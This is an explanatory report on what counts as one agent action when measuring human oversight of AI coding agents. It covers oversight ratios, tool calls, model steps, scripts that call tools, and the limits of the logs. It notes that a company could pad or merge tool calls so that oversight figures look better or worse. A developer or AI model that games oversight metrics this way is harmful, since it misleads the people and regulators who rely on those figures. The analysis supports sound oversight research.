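# What counts as one agent action when measuring human oversight

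## What an oversight ratio is and how an agent session is built

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model uses software tools. It can read files, run programs or send messages, and it goes from one action to the next without waiting for a person each time. Most of the published evidence on how people use agents comes from coding agents, which write and change software. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of a sample of about one million tool uses by customers' agents. Human oversight of an agent is the work people do to direct, check and correct it. Companies and researchers have begun to measure how much of that work people still do as agents take on longer jobs, usually as a ratio.

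An oversight ratio is a fraction:

oversight ratio = H / N

An oversight ratio is H divided by N. H is the number of oversight events, which are recorded acts of human involvement such as a prompt, an approval or rejection, an interruption, an answer to the agent's question, or a review of finished work. N is the amount of agent activity, measured in a chosen unit such as tool calls, sessions or hours. If a person steps in 6 times while an agent makes 60 tool calls over two hours, the ratio is 0.1 events per tool call, or 3 events per hour. A reader who has only one of these figures cannot work out the other.

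Such ratios take two forms. Density is the number of oversight events per unit. Coverage is the share of units that had any human involvement, so H is the number of units with at least one event and the ratio cannot exceed 1. If a developer grants ten approvals in one session and none in the next nine, the density is one approval per session and the coverage is 10 percent. Anthropic publishes both a density (interventions per session) and a coverage (the share of turns with an interruption).

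### Who wants these figures

Developers of agents want oversight ratios as evidence of autonomy, meaning how far an agent works independently of human direction. Anthropic found that its own staff's average number of human interventions per session of Claude Code, its coding agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It concluded that users were granting more autonomy and getting better results. However, Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its own model judged how hard each session was and whether it succeeded. Sessions also have no fixed size, so the fall per session doesn't show whether interventions per tool call fell too.

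The study also found that as users gained experience, they let Claude Code run without approvals more often and interrupted it more often. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift in oversight from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. On that basis, it advised against rules requiring people to approve every action and urged developers to invest in monitoring agents after release. A regulator who looked only at approvals would have seen oversight decline, so the choice of H matters here as much as the choice of N.

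Economic research produces similar figures. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt led to around 10 actions on average. Actions per prompt is an inverted oversight ratio, with the agent's activity in the numerator. The study also used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do and about 20 percent of those on how to do it.

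Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether human oversight can keep pace if AI systems take over the work of building AI. They define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Their main concern is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. A ratio of events to actions can help measure only the oversight a process gets. It counts acts of control, but doesn't measure whether the person understood what they approved or how much checking the work required. If agents become more reliable and need less checking, the ratio could fall without the gap widening.

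Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, several of which concern oversight directly:

- A survey would record, for each high-stakes decision such as launching a training run or deploying a model, how AI was involved and what oversight people exercised over it.
- Time-tracking software would show what share of their hours researchers spend reviewing AI outputs, as against writing code or designing experiments.
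- Companies would take random samples of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests (proposed code changes) and data analyses, and compare how often defects turn up at different levels of human review.
- A permission list would set out which actions AI systems may take, and what human approval each action needs.

Chan and colleagues regard the survey, the time tracking and the permission lists as the most feasible starting points for companies, and the study of defects as the most laborious. The proposal contains no measurements yet. It is useful here because its implied denominators (decisions, working hours, outputs, kinds of action) differ so much from the tool calls and sessions in Anthropic's reports. They acknowledge that actions on a permission list must be specific enough to be meaningful, yet general enough to compare between organisations. They add that companies may differ on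 what counts as a review, from a quick glance to a detailed audit, and that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

### From a message to a final answer

The units in the denominator come from how an agent works. The model operates through a harness, the software that offers it tools, runs them, asks for permission and writes the logs. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses.

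Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The harness sends the message to the model, together with the context, which is everything in the session so far. The model outputs two tool calls, one to read the test file and one to read the code under test. A tool call is one request by the model to run one tool. The harness checks each call against its permission settings, runs it and adds the result to the context. Then it invokes the model again. This time the model outputs a single call to edit a file, and the harness may ask the developer before making the change. The third invocation produces a call to run the tests. The tests pass, the fourth invocation produces a written answer with no tool call, and control returns to the developer.

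A model step is one invocation of the model together with the tool calls it produces. The example has four steps and four tool calls, but they do not match one to one because the first step includes two calls and the last includes none. The developer acted once by typing, and perhaps a second time by approving the edit.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes this structure as a hierarchy of sessions, requests and steps. A session is a continuous record of work with shared context. It contains one or more requests, and each request runs through a loop of steps until the model returns a final answer. This report uses "turn" for *TraceLab*'s "request", because "request" can also mean a call to a model's programming interface or a harness's request for permission. A turn is everything the agent does from a human message until it stops. A task is a piece of work with a goal that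 someone can judge done or not done. It has no level of its own in this hierarchy and may take up part of a session or spread over several.

SyFI, the University of Washington group that publishes the TraceLab data, uses a set of rules to find where each turn in a log begins and ends. The software opens a turn at a new user message when a step follows it, and closes the turn at the agent's last output before another turn opens. If a message arrives while the agent is still working, the harness delivers it along with the next tool result, so Zhu and colleagues classify the step that follows as one that a tool started. A message that never leads to another model call produces no step. Counting human messages by the steps they start would miss both kinds, including the corrections that people type mid-run, which are clear cases of oversight.

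The TraceLab data consist of the logs that Claude Code and Codex write by default, which Zhu and colleagues gathered from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. They cover 4,265 sessions (2,676 from Claude Code and the rest from Codex), 357,161 model steps and 432,510 tool calls. Zhu and colleagues collected the data to help engineers run models more efficiently, not to study oversight. The developers recorded their own daily work, mostly research that involved building and evaluating computer systems, so their habits may differ from those of programmers in industry. Sessions average 9.2 turns and 101.4 tool calls, but the median session has one turn and 25 tool calls, and one session in a hundred has more than 1,400 calls. Averages per session therefore mostly reflect a small number of very long sessions.

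To protect privacy, the public version leaves out the text of messages, tool inputs and tool outputs but keeps their lengths and times. An outside analyst can therefore count a person's prompts but cannot tell a correction from a new assignment.

### What can stand in the numerator

People oversee agents in more ways than any log captures. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers. The interviews asked about oversight before, during and after the agent's work, in that order, which helped to shape the categories. The researchers present the four forms as a way to organise the findings, not as a complete list. The forms still cover a lot that a ratio would have to include,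 and they leave very different traces.

Developers set some controls before they send any prompt, by listing forbidden actions, adjusting how much the agent may do alone, or maintaining a file of standing instructions. One participant kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. Zhu and colleagues report that session logs record the permission mode, but that mode is a condition of the session, not an event within it. A rule that a developer writes once may block dangerous commands for months, but a count of events would include it only once, or not at all if the developer wrote it outside the session.

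Joint planning happens mostly through prompts, so it appears in the log. Participants drafted plans with the agent, split the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves, partly to reduce later review and repair. A log records a careful design discussion as several user messages and a careless "try again" as one more, and a message count treats them all alike.

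Live monitoring shows up in the log only when it leads to an intervention. If a developer watches an agent for twenty minutes and sees nothing wrong, the log is the same as if they had been away. Participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched closely. The researchers suspect this was because people gave agents small jobs, which often finished within a minute, so the finding may not apply to longer jobs.

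Participants discussed review after the work was done more than any other form of oversight, but session logs barely record it. Developers read the changed code in other programs, run tests, or ask a second model to judge the result. One participant said he read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, yet their session logs look alike if neither types anything further. Some reviews leave a record elsewhere, such as a colleague's comments on a pull request, but someone has to link that record to the session before it can be included in the ratio. A review that leads to a new prompt appears in the log only as that prompt. Participants also said they had to look through the code again after each round of fixes, so a single logged message may represent a second full reading.

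The default logs also record approvals poorly. Zhu and colleagues describe logs that contain session details, user messages, reasoning, output text, tool calls and tool results, but no separate entry for approvals. They could only hypothesize that waiting for approval, by a person or an automatic check, explains some of the longest delays around Codex's shell commands.

Claude Code can export more through separate usage data, called telemetry. Anthropic lists a record for each prompt, model request and tool result, along with a counter of decisions about tools. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, describes an event that distinguishes automatic approvals from approvals by the user. An organisation has to switch telemetry on, and the text of prompts is hidden by default. Stored session logs from ordinary users don't include this telemetry.

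Even with full records, someone must decide what counts as human involvement. When Claude Code stops to ask a question and the person answers, the answer is an oversight event, even though the agent started the exchange. This matters most for difficult work, because Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that the gap widens as tasks get more complex. Anthropic also had a model judge whether a human was involved in each tool call by its customers' agents. The model was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one where there was none. Many transcripts contain text from people who are not steering the agent, such as messages it is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

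### A worked session

In an invented example session, a developer wants a command-line program to accept a range of dates. She describes the change in her first prompt, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests. Her second prompt asks for better error messages. The agent starts to rewrite an unrelated part of the program, so she interrupts it and redirects it with a third prompt. During the session, the harness asks her to approve four tool calls, and she approves them all. Its rules allow the other calls to run without her approval.

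| What one counts | Count |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 3 |
| Approvals | 4 |
| Interruptions | 1 |
| All oversight events | 8 |
| Model steps | 30 |
| Tool calls | 40 |
| Shell calls, among the tool calls | 25 |
| File edits, among the tool calls | 8 |
| File reads, among the tool calls | 7 |
| Shell commands, inside the 25 shell calls | 60 |
| Commits | 2 |
| Turns | 3 |
| Tasks | 1 |
| Elapsed time | 48 minutes |
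| Agent working time | 30 minutes |

The shell commands outnumber the shell calls because one call can run several programs in a row. A commit is a saved set of changes in the project's version history. Elapsed time is clock time from start to finish, and agent working time is the part during which the model or its tools were running. Only one agent worked here, so it spent the remaining 18 minutes waiting for the developer to read, type or approve. She also read the changes before each later prompt and again at the end, but that reading left no record and isn't counted in the eight events.

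## What makes something one action

The worked session contained 60 shell commands, 40 tool calls, 8 file edits and 3 turns, and any of these could be counted as its actions. Saying that the agent "took 40 actions" treats the tool call as the natural size of an action. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether actions have a natural size, a dispute that began with a question about counting.

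### One action or several

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagined a man who moves his arm up and down on a pump handle, and in doing so operates the pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. She concluded that he performs one action rather than four. In those circumstances, moving his arm is operating the pump, and operating the pump is refilling the supply. The four descriptions form a series in which each one after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes.

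Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, gave the same answer for a simpler case. Someone comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted one action with four descriptions. In a later essay in the book, he considered a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. We can describe what she did narrowly (she moved her hand) or widely (she killed the king), and the philosopher Joel Feinberg named this stretching the accordion effect. Davidson argued that "there are no further actions, only further descriptions", because once the queen has moved her hand, the poison kills the king without her doing anything more.

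Davidson accepted an awkward consequence of this. If someone on Earth poisons a spaceship's water tank and the traveller drinks from it on Mars, the killing is over once the poison has been poured, long before the death. He thought this sounds wrong mainly because people don't call the pouring a killing until the victim has died.

Goldman defended the opposite view in *Action and Crime*, a 1994 reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore. He held that flipping the switch, turning on a floodlight and alerting a burglar are three actions. He relied on the principle that if two names pick out one thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true under the other. Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. His playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. If so, they are different actions. Goldman also pointed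 to the word "by", which links such actions. A chess player checkmates his opponent by moving his queen, but doesn't move his queen by checkmating his opponent. If the two were one action, the relation should hold in both directions.

Moore answered arguments of this kind by saying that the strange sentences are true but odd to say, just as it is odd to say that the most discussed event of the decade caused a lot of discussion. Goldman replied that that sentence is odd because it repeats itself, but the sentence about Dolly and Molly repeats nothing. His reply seems right about the example, but it doesn't settle the matter, since someone already convinced by the case of the queen can still look for another explanation of the oddity.

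Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, calls the two camps unifiers and multipliers, terms he takes from Irving Thalberg. He sides with the unifiers but points out that Anscombe's choice between one and four is artificial, because much more goes on at the pump than her four descriptions mention. Other philosophers take positions in between. Beardsley (1975), in *Actions and Events*, counted an action and its causal result as two, such as flipping the switch and alerting the prowler, but counted doing something and doing it slowly as one.

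How many actions a person is counted as performing can have practical consequences. Pfeifer quotes Beardsley's example of a woman in New Jersey who shot her boyfriend and received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two weapons charges could each deserve a punishment unless they were for distinct actions.

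### A script that edits ten files

Suppose a coding agent makes one tool call that runs a script that changes ten files. None of these philosophers was writing about software, so applying their views requires assuming that the tool call corresponds to the hand movement. Davidson also held that an event is someone's action only if it is intentional under some description. Whether language models have intentions is disputed, but the counting problem doesn't depend on the answer.

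On Davidson's account, an agent that runs one script to reformat ten files performs one action. "Running the script", "reformatting the project" and "editing the tenth file" all describe that action, and the ten changed files are its effects. But if the agent makes a separate call for each file, it performs ten actions, even if the files end up the same. Davidson allowed that some results take several actions in a row, as when a marksman loads the gun, raises it, aims and pulls the trigger.

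On Goldman's account, the agent runs the script and also performs ten edits. The edits are separate branches from the same call, like Dolly's falling asleep and Molly's waking, because the agent doesn't edit the second file by editing the first. The total is more than eleven, since Goldman also treats saying "hello" and saying "hello" very loudly as two actions. Moore objected that this makes even the laziest people very busy. Goldman answered that busyness depends on energy, industry, exertion or attentiveness, not on the number of acts.

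Goldman's answer matters for oversight ratios because people who divide by the number of actions usually want that number to reflect how much the agent did. He also showed how to avoid inflating the count by counting one type of act at a time. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, there is one kissing, not three. For the script, the count is one launch or ten file edits, and adding the two would serve no purpose.

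Davidson imposed a similar restriction for a different reason. He thought that nobody can say how many events happened between Easter and Christmas, but that people can count rings of a bell, eclipses of the moon or major wars, because each of those terms comes with a principle for counting. He did propose a general test for whether two descriptions fit the same event, which is whether the event has the same causes and effects under both. He later conceded to the philosopher W. V. Quine that the test was circular, and even a sound test of that kind wouldn't give the total number of events.

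So "How many actions did the agent take?" has no answer until someone names a kind of action, such as a shell call. *Counting Actions* (1980), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, goes further and rejects all three major views, arguing that circumstances, not the concept of an action, determine whether someone did one thing or two. This fits the script well, since it is one action to an engineer paying for model calls and ten to a reviewer who has to read the changes.

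Descriptions affect the numerator too. Davidson observed that a reason explains an action only under some of its descriptions. Wanting light explains why a man flipped a switch, but not why he alerted a prowler by doing so. Approvals work in much the same way. A developer who allows a call because it reads "run the formatter" has approved it under that description, and she may not know that it will rewrite ten files. The log still contains one approval for one call, which looks like complete oversight.

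### Options

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, has a formal version of the same problem. In the standard model, the system is in some state at each time step and chooses an action from a set defined by the designer. A robot's actions could be small changes in the force on each joint, or something like "pick up the cup".

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, showed how to have both at once. They defined an option as a course of behaviour with three parts:

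- I, the set of states in which the option may start.
- π, the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- β, the stopping rule, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

"Repair the failing test" could be an option for a coding agent. It may start in any state in which the test fails, its policy is to read, edit and rerun, and it stops with probability 1 when the test passes. An ordinary action is the special case of an option that always stops after one step. The system can then choose between long and short options in the same calculation. The value of choosing option o in state s, if the system makes the best choices afterwards, is

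Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

Here E is the expected value, r₁ to rₖ are the rewards from each step, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and k is the number of steps the option lasts. The last term is the value of the best next option o′ in the state s′ where the first option stopped. The formula contains one choice and k steps. If the agent needs twelve steps to repair the test, it has made one choice at the level of options and twelve at the level of steps, and both counts are correct.

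The size of an action is therefore a modelling choice. Sutton and colleagues justified larger actions by their usefulness. In one of their examples, a system finding its way through four connected rooms plans much faster with options that lead to the doorways than with single moves from square to square. They also showed that if a system switches partway through an option whenever another becomes more valuable, it does at least as well as it would by letting each option finish.

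A developer who agrees a plan with an agent has approved something like an option, and if she interrupts the agent halfway through, she intervenes at a finer level than the one she approved. A designer who uses options specifies in advance where each may start and stop, but a coding agent's logs contain only the steps, so anyone who wants to count larger actions has to decide afterwards where each one began and ended.

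### Five tests for a unit

If we choose what counts as one action, that choice can suit a purpose well or badly. People usually want an oversight ratio to compare how closely humans oversaw agents in two periods, user groups or products. Five tests for the unit follow from that purpose.

A unit passes the logging test if an analyst can count it from existing records. Tool calls pass because the harness logs each one. The "meaningful decisions" that Anthropic had a model list fail because another model might produce a different list.

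A unit of action passes the splitting test if its count stays the same when someone splits or merges the same work. An agent that deletes a folder and then creates a new one runs two shell commands whether it sends them together or separately, but it makes one tool call in the first case and two in the second.

Under the stepping-in test, a new action begins only where a person could have stepped in. The ten-file script is one action because the developer can refuse to let it start, but she can't approve six of its edits and refuse the seventh, since the harness doesn't pause between them. An analyst who divides her one approval by ten file edits wrongly implies that she neglected nine other chances to step in.

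A unit passes the harness test if it means the same thing in every harness. One harness might offer a tool for editing files, while another has the model edit them with shell commands. An analyst who counted calls to an editing tool would find many edits in the first harness and none in the second.

A unit passes the inflation test if nobody can easily change the count without changing the work. This matters because the people who publish the figures often have an interest in them. A company that wants its agent to look autonomous could have it check the state of the project after every edit, which would add tool calls and reduce the number of interventions per call. A company that wants to look careful could merge calls to raise that number. Chan and colleagues' worry that firms might understate their automation also applies here.

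### Two agents that do identical work

A thought experiment shows that the tests conflict. Two agents each receive the same single prompt and run the same three commands in the same order, with the same results. The commands delete an old build of a program, make a new one and upload it to a public server. One agent sends all three commands in one tool call. The other sends three calls, waiting for each result before sending the next. The harness asks the developer to approve every call, and she approves them all.

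| What one counts | Three commands in one call | Three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 3 | 3 |
| Tool calls | 1 | 3 |
| Turns | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals | 1 | 3 |
| Prompts per tool call | 1 | 0.33 |
| Prompts per shell command | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Approvals per tool call | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals per shell command | 0.33 | 1 |

Prompts per tool call make it look as if the developer directed the first agent three times as closely, although she typed the same words to both. Counting prompts per shell command removes that false difference. For approvals, counting by tool call hides a real difference. Approvals per tool call are equal, although the developer had more control over the second agent because she could read the output of the build before deciding about the upload. With the first agent, she had to accept or refuse all three commands before any had run. Approvals per shell command reflect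 this difference.

The thought experiment supports a short argument that no unit can pass both the splitting test and the stepping-in test:

1. The same work can come with more or fewer points at which a person could step in.
2. A unit passes the stepping-in test only if its count rises and falls with the number of those points.
3. A unit passes the splitting test only if its count is the same for the same work, however the agent divides it up.
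4. Therefore no unit passes both tests.

The two agents show that the number of points at which a person could step in can vary while the work stays the same, and the splitting test requires that the count of actions not vary in that case. The argument is weakest in its strict reading of the stepping-in test. A looser reading could require only that each unit contain at least one point at which a person could step in. Some larger units would then pass in this example, such as the turn, since both agents completed one turn and the developer could step in during it.

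Larger units fail other tests. A developer can put three requests into one message or send them as three, so the number of turns also changes without any change in the work. A task, such as "publish the new version", stays the same either way, but the logs don't mark tasks, so someone has to judge where each one begins and ends. Different companies will judge differently, and a company that does its own judging can divide its work into small tasks. Hours are easy to log and have the same length in every harness, but a slower model or an idle session adds hours without adding work. This part of the argument covers only the available candidates, so it shows that a unit passing all five tests is unlikely, not that it is impossible.

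The best objection is that the outside world fixes the unit for some actions. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a bank. The bank records ten payments whether the agent makes them from one script or through ten calls, and it can hold each one until a person confirms it. A payment is the same thing in any harness, and nobody can raise the count without moving money. That unit comes close to passing all five tests. The same could be true of emails or public releases, if someone builds a checkpoint that the agent can't avoid.

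The objection is right about such actions and is a good reason to count them separately. The unit is still imperfect, since an agent can split one payment of £1,000 into ten of £100. The greater difficulty is that it covers so little of an agent's activity. In the worked session the agent read files, edited them and ran tests on the developer's own machine. Nothing passed through an outside checkpoint, so a ratio limited to actions of this kind would have had a denominator of zero.

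## Tool calls and model steps

Few of an agent's actions pass through an outside checkpoint such as a bank, so people who measure oversight usually count something the harness already records, most often tool calls. Every call carries an identifier because the harness has to match each result to the request that produced it. In the sample code in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, a call to read a file has an identifier, and the file's contents come back under the same one. An analyst can count the distinct identifiers without knowing what any of the tools did.

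The identifiers also prevent double counting. Codex can print its work as a stream of events, and according to OpenAI's documentation, the start and completion of an item, such as a command, are separate events. Someone who counted events would count many commands twice. The stream also lists the agent's messages as items, so it contains more items than tool calls.

### Anthropic's sample of public API calls

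Other companies build their own agents on Claude by sending requests through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic has no reliable way to link these requests into sessions and knows little about how its customers' agents are built, so it couldn't count sessions or tasks. It could see each tool call and the conversation that led to it, so it analysed the calls one at a time. As a result, it couldn't reconstruct how single calls added up to longer pieces of work.

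The study, published in February 2026, drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude classified each one, with these results:

| What Claude estimated | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard | 80% |
| A human is in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% |
| A human is involved, among calls on minimal-complexity tasks | 87% |
| A human is involved, among calls on high-complexity tasks | 67% |

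The figures for human involvement measure coverage. The 80 percent figure is broader because a safeguard can either restrict what the agent may do or require human approval.

Claude classified each call using its full context, including the conversation so far and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the customer's software gives the model). Evidence of human involvement could come from anywhere in that context. If an employee types one instruction and the agent then makes 30 calls, Claude could reasonably find a person involved in all 30. The 73 percent therefore doesn't mean that people approved, or even looked at, 73 percent of the calls.

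Anthropic treats these estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, since Claude erred mostly by seeing a person who wasn't there. A simple formula shows the effect. If the true share of calls with a human involved is p, and Claude wrongly sees a person in a fraction f of the other calls, then

measured share = p + f(1 − p)

With a measured share of 73 percent, the true share would be 70 percent if f were 0.1 and 64 percent if f were 0.25. These values of f are only illustrations.

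The bound covers only what was in the API request Claude received. Anthropic acknowledges that a customer's staff may review an agent's work afterwards in another system, which the request would not show. The 73 percent could therefore be too high as a measure of people steering agents while they work, and too low as a measure of all the oversight they receive.

The gap between simple and complex tasks is harder to interpret. Anthropic's examples of the two extremes are editing a line of code and writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations for the lower figure on complex tasks. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. It couldn't test the second explanation because it can't measure how experienced its API customers' users are.

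The first explanation depends on whether oversight is measured per call or per task. If a person is involved in both of the calls needed to edit a line of code and in 200 of the 300 needed to write a compiler, coverage falls from 100 percent to 67 percent, although the person oversaw far more calls for the compiler. Coverage per call can be lower on complex tasks even when people put more effort into each task. Lower coverage does still mean that more calls went ahead without anyone involved, which matters if each call carries its own risk.

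Sampling by call also gives more weight to customers whose agents make more calls. Suppose nine customers each run an agent that makes 10 calls a day, and a person is involved in every call. A tenth customer's agent makes 910 calls a day with nobody involved. A person is then involved in only 9 percent of the 1,000 calls, although 90 percent of customers have a person involved in every call. Anthropic says that its sample over-represents deployments with many calls in a row, such as software engineering agents that edit files repeatedly.

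In the TraceLab data, a session at the 99th percentile has about 58 times as many tool calls as the median session, so a randomly drawn call is about 58 times as likely to come from the larger session. Sampling by call is appropriate for measuring how much agent activity has a human involved. To find the share of sessions with human involvement, an analyst could weight each call by one divided by the number of calls in its session, but Anthropic's API data lacks the necessary link between calls and sessions.

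A percentage of calls also gives every call the same importance. Only 0.8 percent of the calls seemed irreversible, so coverage of 73 percent could include all of them or none. Anthropic addressed this by having Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaging the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security evaluations. The scores are rough, but they show that an analyst can sort tool calls by what they do, which is much harder with a session that contains hundreds of different actions.

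### Several calls in one step

A model can call several tools at once. According to Anthropic's documentation on tool use, Claude then puts all the calls in one message, and the harness returns all the results together in the next. This is one model step with several calls, and the model chooses all of them before it receives any results.

In the TraceLab data, model steps average 1.2 tool calls each. The median step makes one call, and only 1% of steps make more than four. The average is 1.01 for Claude Code and 1.34 for Codex. These averages understate how often calls run in parallel, because they include steps in which the model only writes an answer. An average turn has 10.8 calls and 7.8 steps that begin with a tool result. Each of those 7.8 steps follows a step that made at least one call, so the steps that made any calls averaged about 1.4.

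Instructions may explain part of the difference between the products. OpenAI recommends prompting GPT-5.3-Codex to decide which files it needs before making any call, request them together, and read them one by one only when that is logically unavoidable. A company can therefore change the number of steps by editing the prompt.

The worked session had 30 model steps, 40 tool calls and 8 oversight events, which is 0.27 events per step and 0.20 per call. If each of the seven file reads took its own step, a new instruction that makes the agent request all seven at once would cut the session to 24 steps. Events per step would rise to 0.33, even though the developer typed and approved the same things, while events per call would stay at 0.20.

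The step is still a better unit than the tool call for some kinds of oversight. A correction that a developer types mid-run can influence the model only at the next step, so five parallel reads give her one opportunity to redirect the agent. But a harness can request approval for each call separately, so if one step contains four calls, she may be able to allow three and refuse the fourth. Prompts and corrections are therefore better measured against steps, and approvals against calls. No single denominator suits a ratio that combines all three in its numerator, like the 8 events above.

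### Scripts that call tools

The number of tool calls and the number of model steps differ much more when the model writes a program that calls tools, which is known as programmatic tool calling. *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)* (Navid, 2025) introduced developers to Anthropic's version in November 2025. *Programmatic Tool Calling* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI released with its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, in which the model writes JavaScript. OpenAI's version works in Codex's command-line program. The TraceLab logs end in June 2026, so their average of 1.34 calls per step for Codex predates this feature.

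The current documentation, Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With ordinary calls, the model requests the first employee's expenses, reads the result, requests the next, and so on through 20 round trips. With programmatic calling, the process is as follows:

1. The model writes a Python script that looks up each employee and compares spending with the limit.
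2. The script runs in an isolated environment, and pauses when it reaches a call to a tool.
3. The customer's software receives the call, runs the tool and sends back the result.
4. The script continues, without the result entering the model's context.
5. When the script finishes, the model receives only its output, which in this case is the list of employees who overspent.

If a manager types one prompt to request this check, the measured oversight depends on how the agent makes the 20 lookups and which calls the analyst counts:

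| How the agent makes 20 lookups | Model steps | Tool calls counted | Prompts per step | Prompts per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls, one per step | 21 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary calls, all in one step | 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A script, counting the lookups | 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A script, counting only its launch | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each row includes a final step in which the model writes its answer. The manager did the same thing in all four cases, but the prompts per call vary by a factor of 20 and the prompts per step by a factor of 10.

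An analyst can use Anthropic's records to separate the lookups from the launch. Each call made by a script has its own identifier and a field naming the script run that made it. Anthropic also counts each of these calls separately towards the customer's request limits. It makes sense to count the lookups and leave out the launch, for the reason Goldman gave for counting one type of act at a time. If an analyst has data only on launches, heavy users of scripts will look more closely supervised than they are.

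Counting API requests can overstate the number of model steps. Whenever the script pauses, the customer's software sends a new request containing the tool's result, but the model doesn't run again until the script finishes. If the lookups run one after another, the customer's software sends 21 requests while the model completes two steps.

Unlike the earlier script, which edited ten files without pausing, scripts of this kind return control to the customer's software at each lookup. The software could then ask a person before running the tool, and return an error if the person refuses. Each lookup is therefore a point at which someone could step in, provided the customer builds the checkpoint.

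However, the documentation shows that a person can do less at these points than between ordinary calls. The customer's reply to an ordinary call can include text with the result, but while a script is waiting for a result, the reply can contain only tool results. A correction typed after the third lookup therefore can't reach the model until the script finishes. The person can still stop the script but can't redirect the model before the script ends.

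Both companies also discourage developers from using scripts where people need to approve actions. Anthropic lists tools that need immediate user feedback between calls as a poor fit. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls where the work requires approval or where each result needs fresh judgement from the model. If developers follow this advice, most script calls will be ones that nobody intended to approve individually. Counting them will lower approvals per call, even if people approve every sensitive action as carefully as before. Reporting direct calls and script calls separately would avoid this.

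Developers can save money by switching to programmatic calling. In Anthropic's tests on an agent with 75 project-management tools, it reduced the input text that customers pay for by about 38 percent, with no loss of accuracy. But in a test of customer-service conversations, where the agent makes only one or two calls in each turn, it raised costs by about 8 percent. Agents that control a computer's screen or a browser through Anthropic's own toolsets can't make those calls from scripts. Any effect on oversight ratios will therefore be uneven, and largest for agents that repeat the same operation on many items.

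### Calls that wait, fail or start another agent

Codex has a tool called write_stdin, which the agent can use to wait for a running command to finish, type input into it, or interrupt it. Of the 253,391 Codex tool calls that Zhu and colleagues have timings for, about 61,000 (24 percent) are write_stdin calls. These calls take up 75 percent of the total time, mostly spent waiting. Many involve almost no output from the model, and Zhu and colleagues attribute to them a cluster of outputs of about 40 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

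Most people wouldn't call waiting for a test to finish a new action. Leaving out the write_stdin calls reduces the number of timed calls from 253,000 to about 192,000 and raises any density measured per call by nearly a third.

The number of such calls depends on how long each one may wait. An add-on for the coding agent Pi has the same pair of tools, one to start a command and one to write to it. A call that starts a command returns within 30 seconds, and a call that only waits returns within 290 seconds. A ten-minute test run then takes one call to start and two to wait, or 19 to wait if the agent checks every 30 seconds. In a harness whose shell tool returns only when the command ends, the run is a single call. Codex's time limits may differ from Pi's, but any limit of this kind makes the count depend on the harness.

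Excluding every write_stdin call could remove important actions, such as the agent typing "y" when a program prompts "Delete all files?" An analyst with the full log can exclude only the calls that send nothing to the program. The public TraceLab data give only the length of each input, which may not be enough to tell a "y" from an empty message.

A refused tool call still counts as a call, because a call is a request and exists whether or not the tool runs. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, the developer refuses, and the agent then asks to rename it, which she allows. The agent has made two calls, and there have been two oversight events, but only one change. Both calls belong in the denominator when measuring how often she controls what the agent tries to do, but refused calls should be excluded when measuring how much of the agent's work she oversaw, where the event log marks them.

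Retries also add calls, and a slow human can cause them. If a script waits more than about four minutes for a tool's result, Anthropic returns an error to the script, and Claude typically tries again. If the customer's software asks a manager to approve a lookup and she takes five minutes, the log may show two calls instead of one. The extra call lowers the measured density of oversight, even if she took that long because she was reviewing the request carefully.

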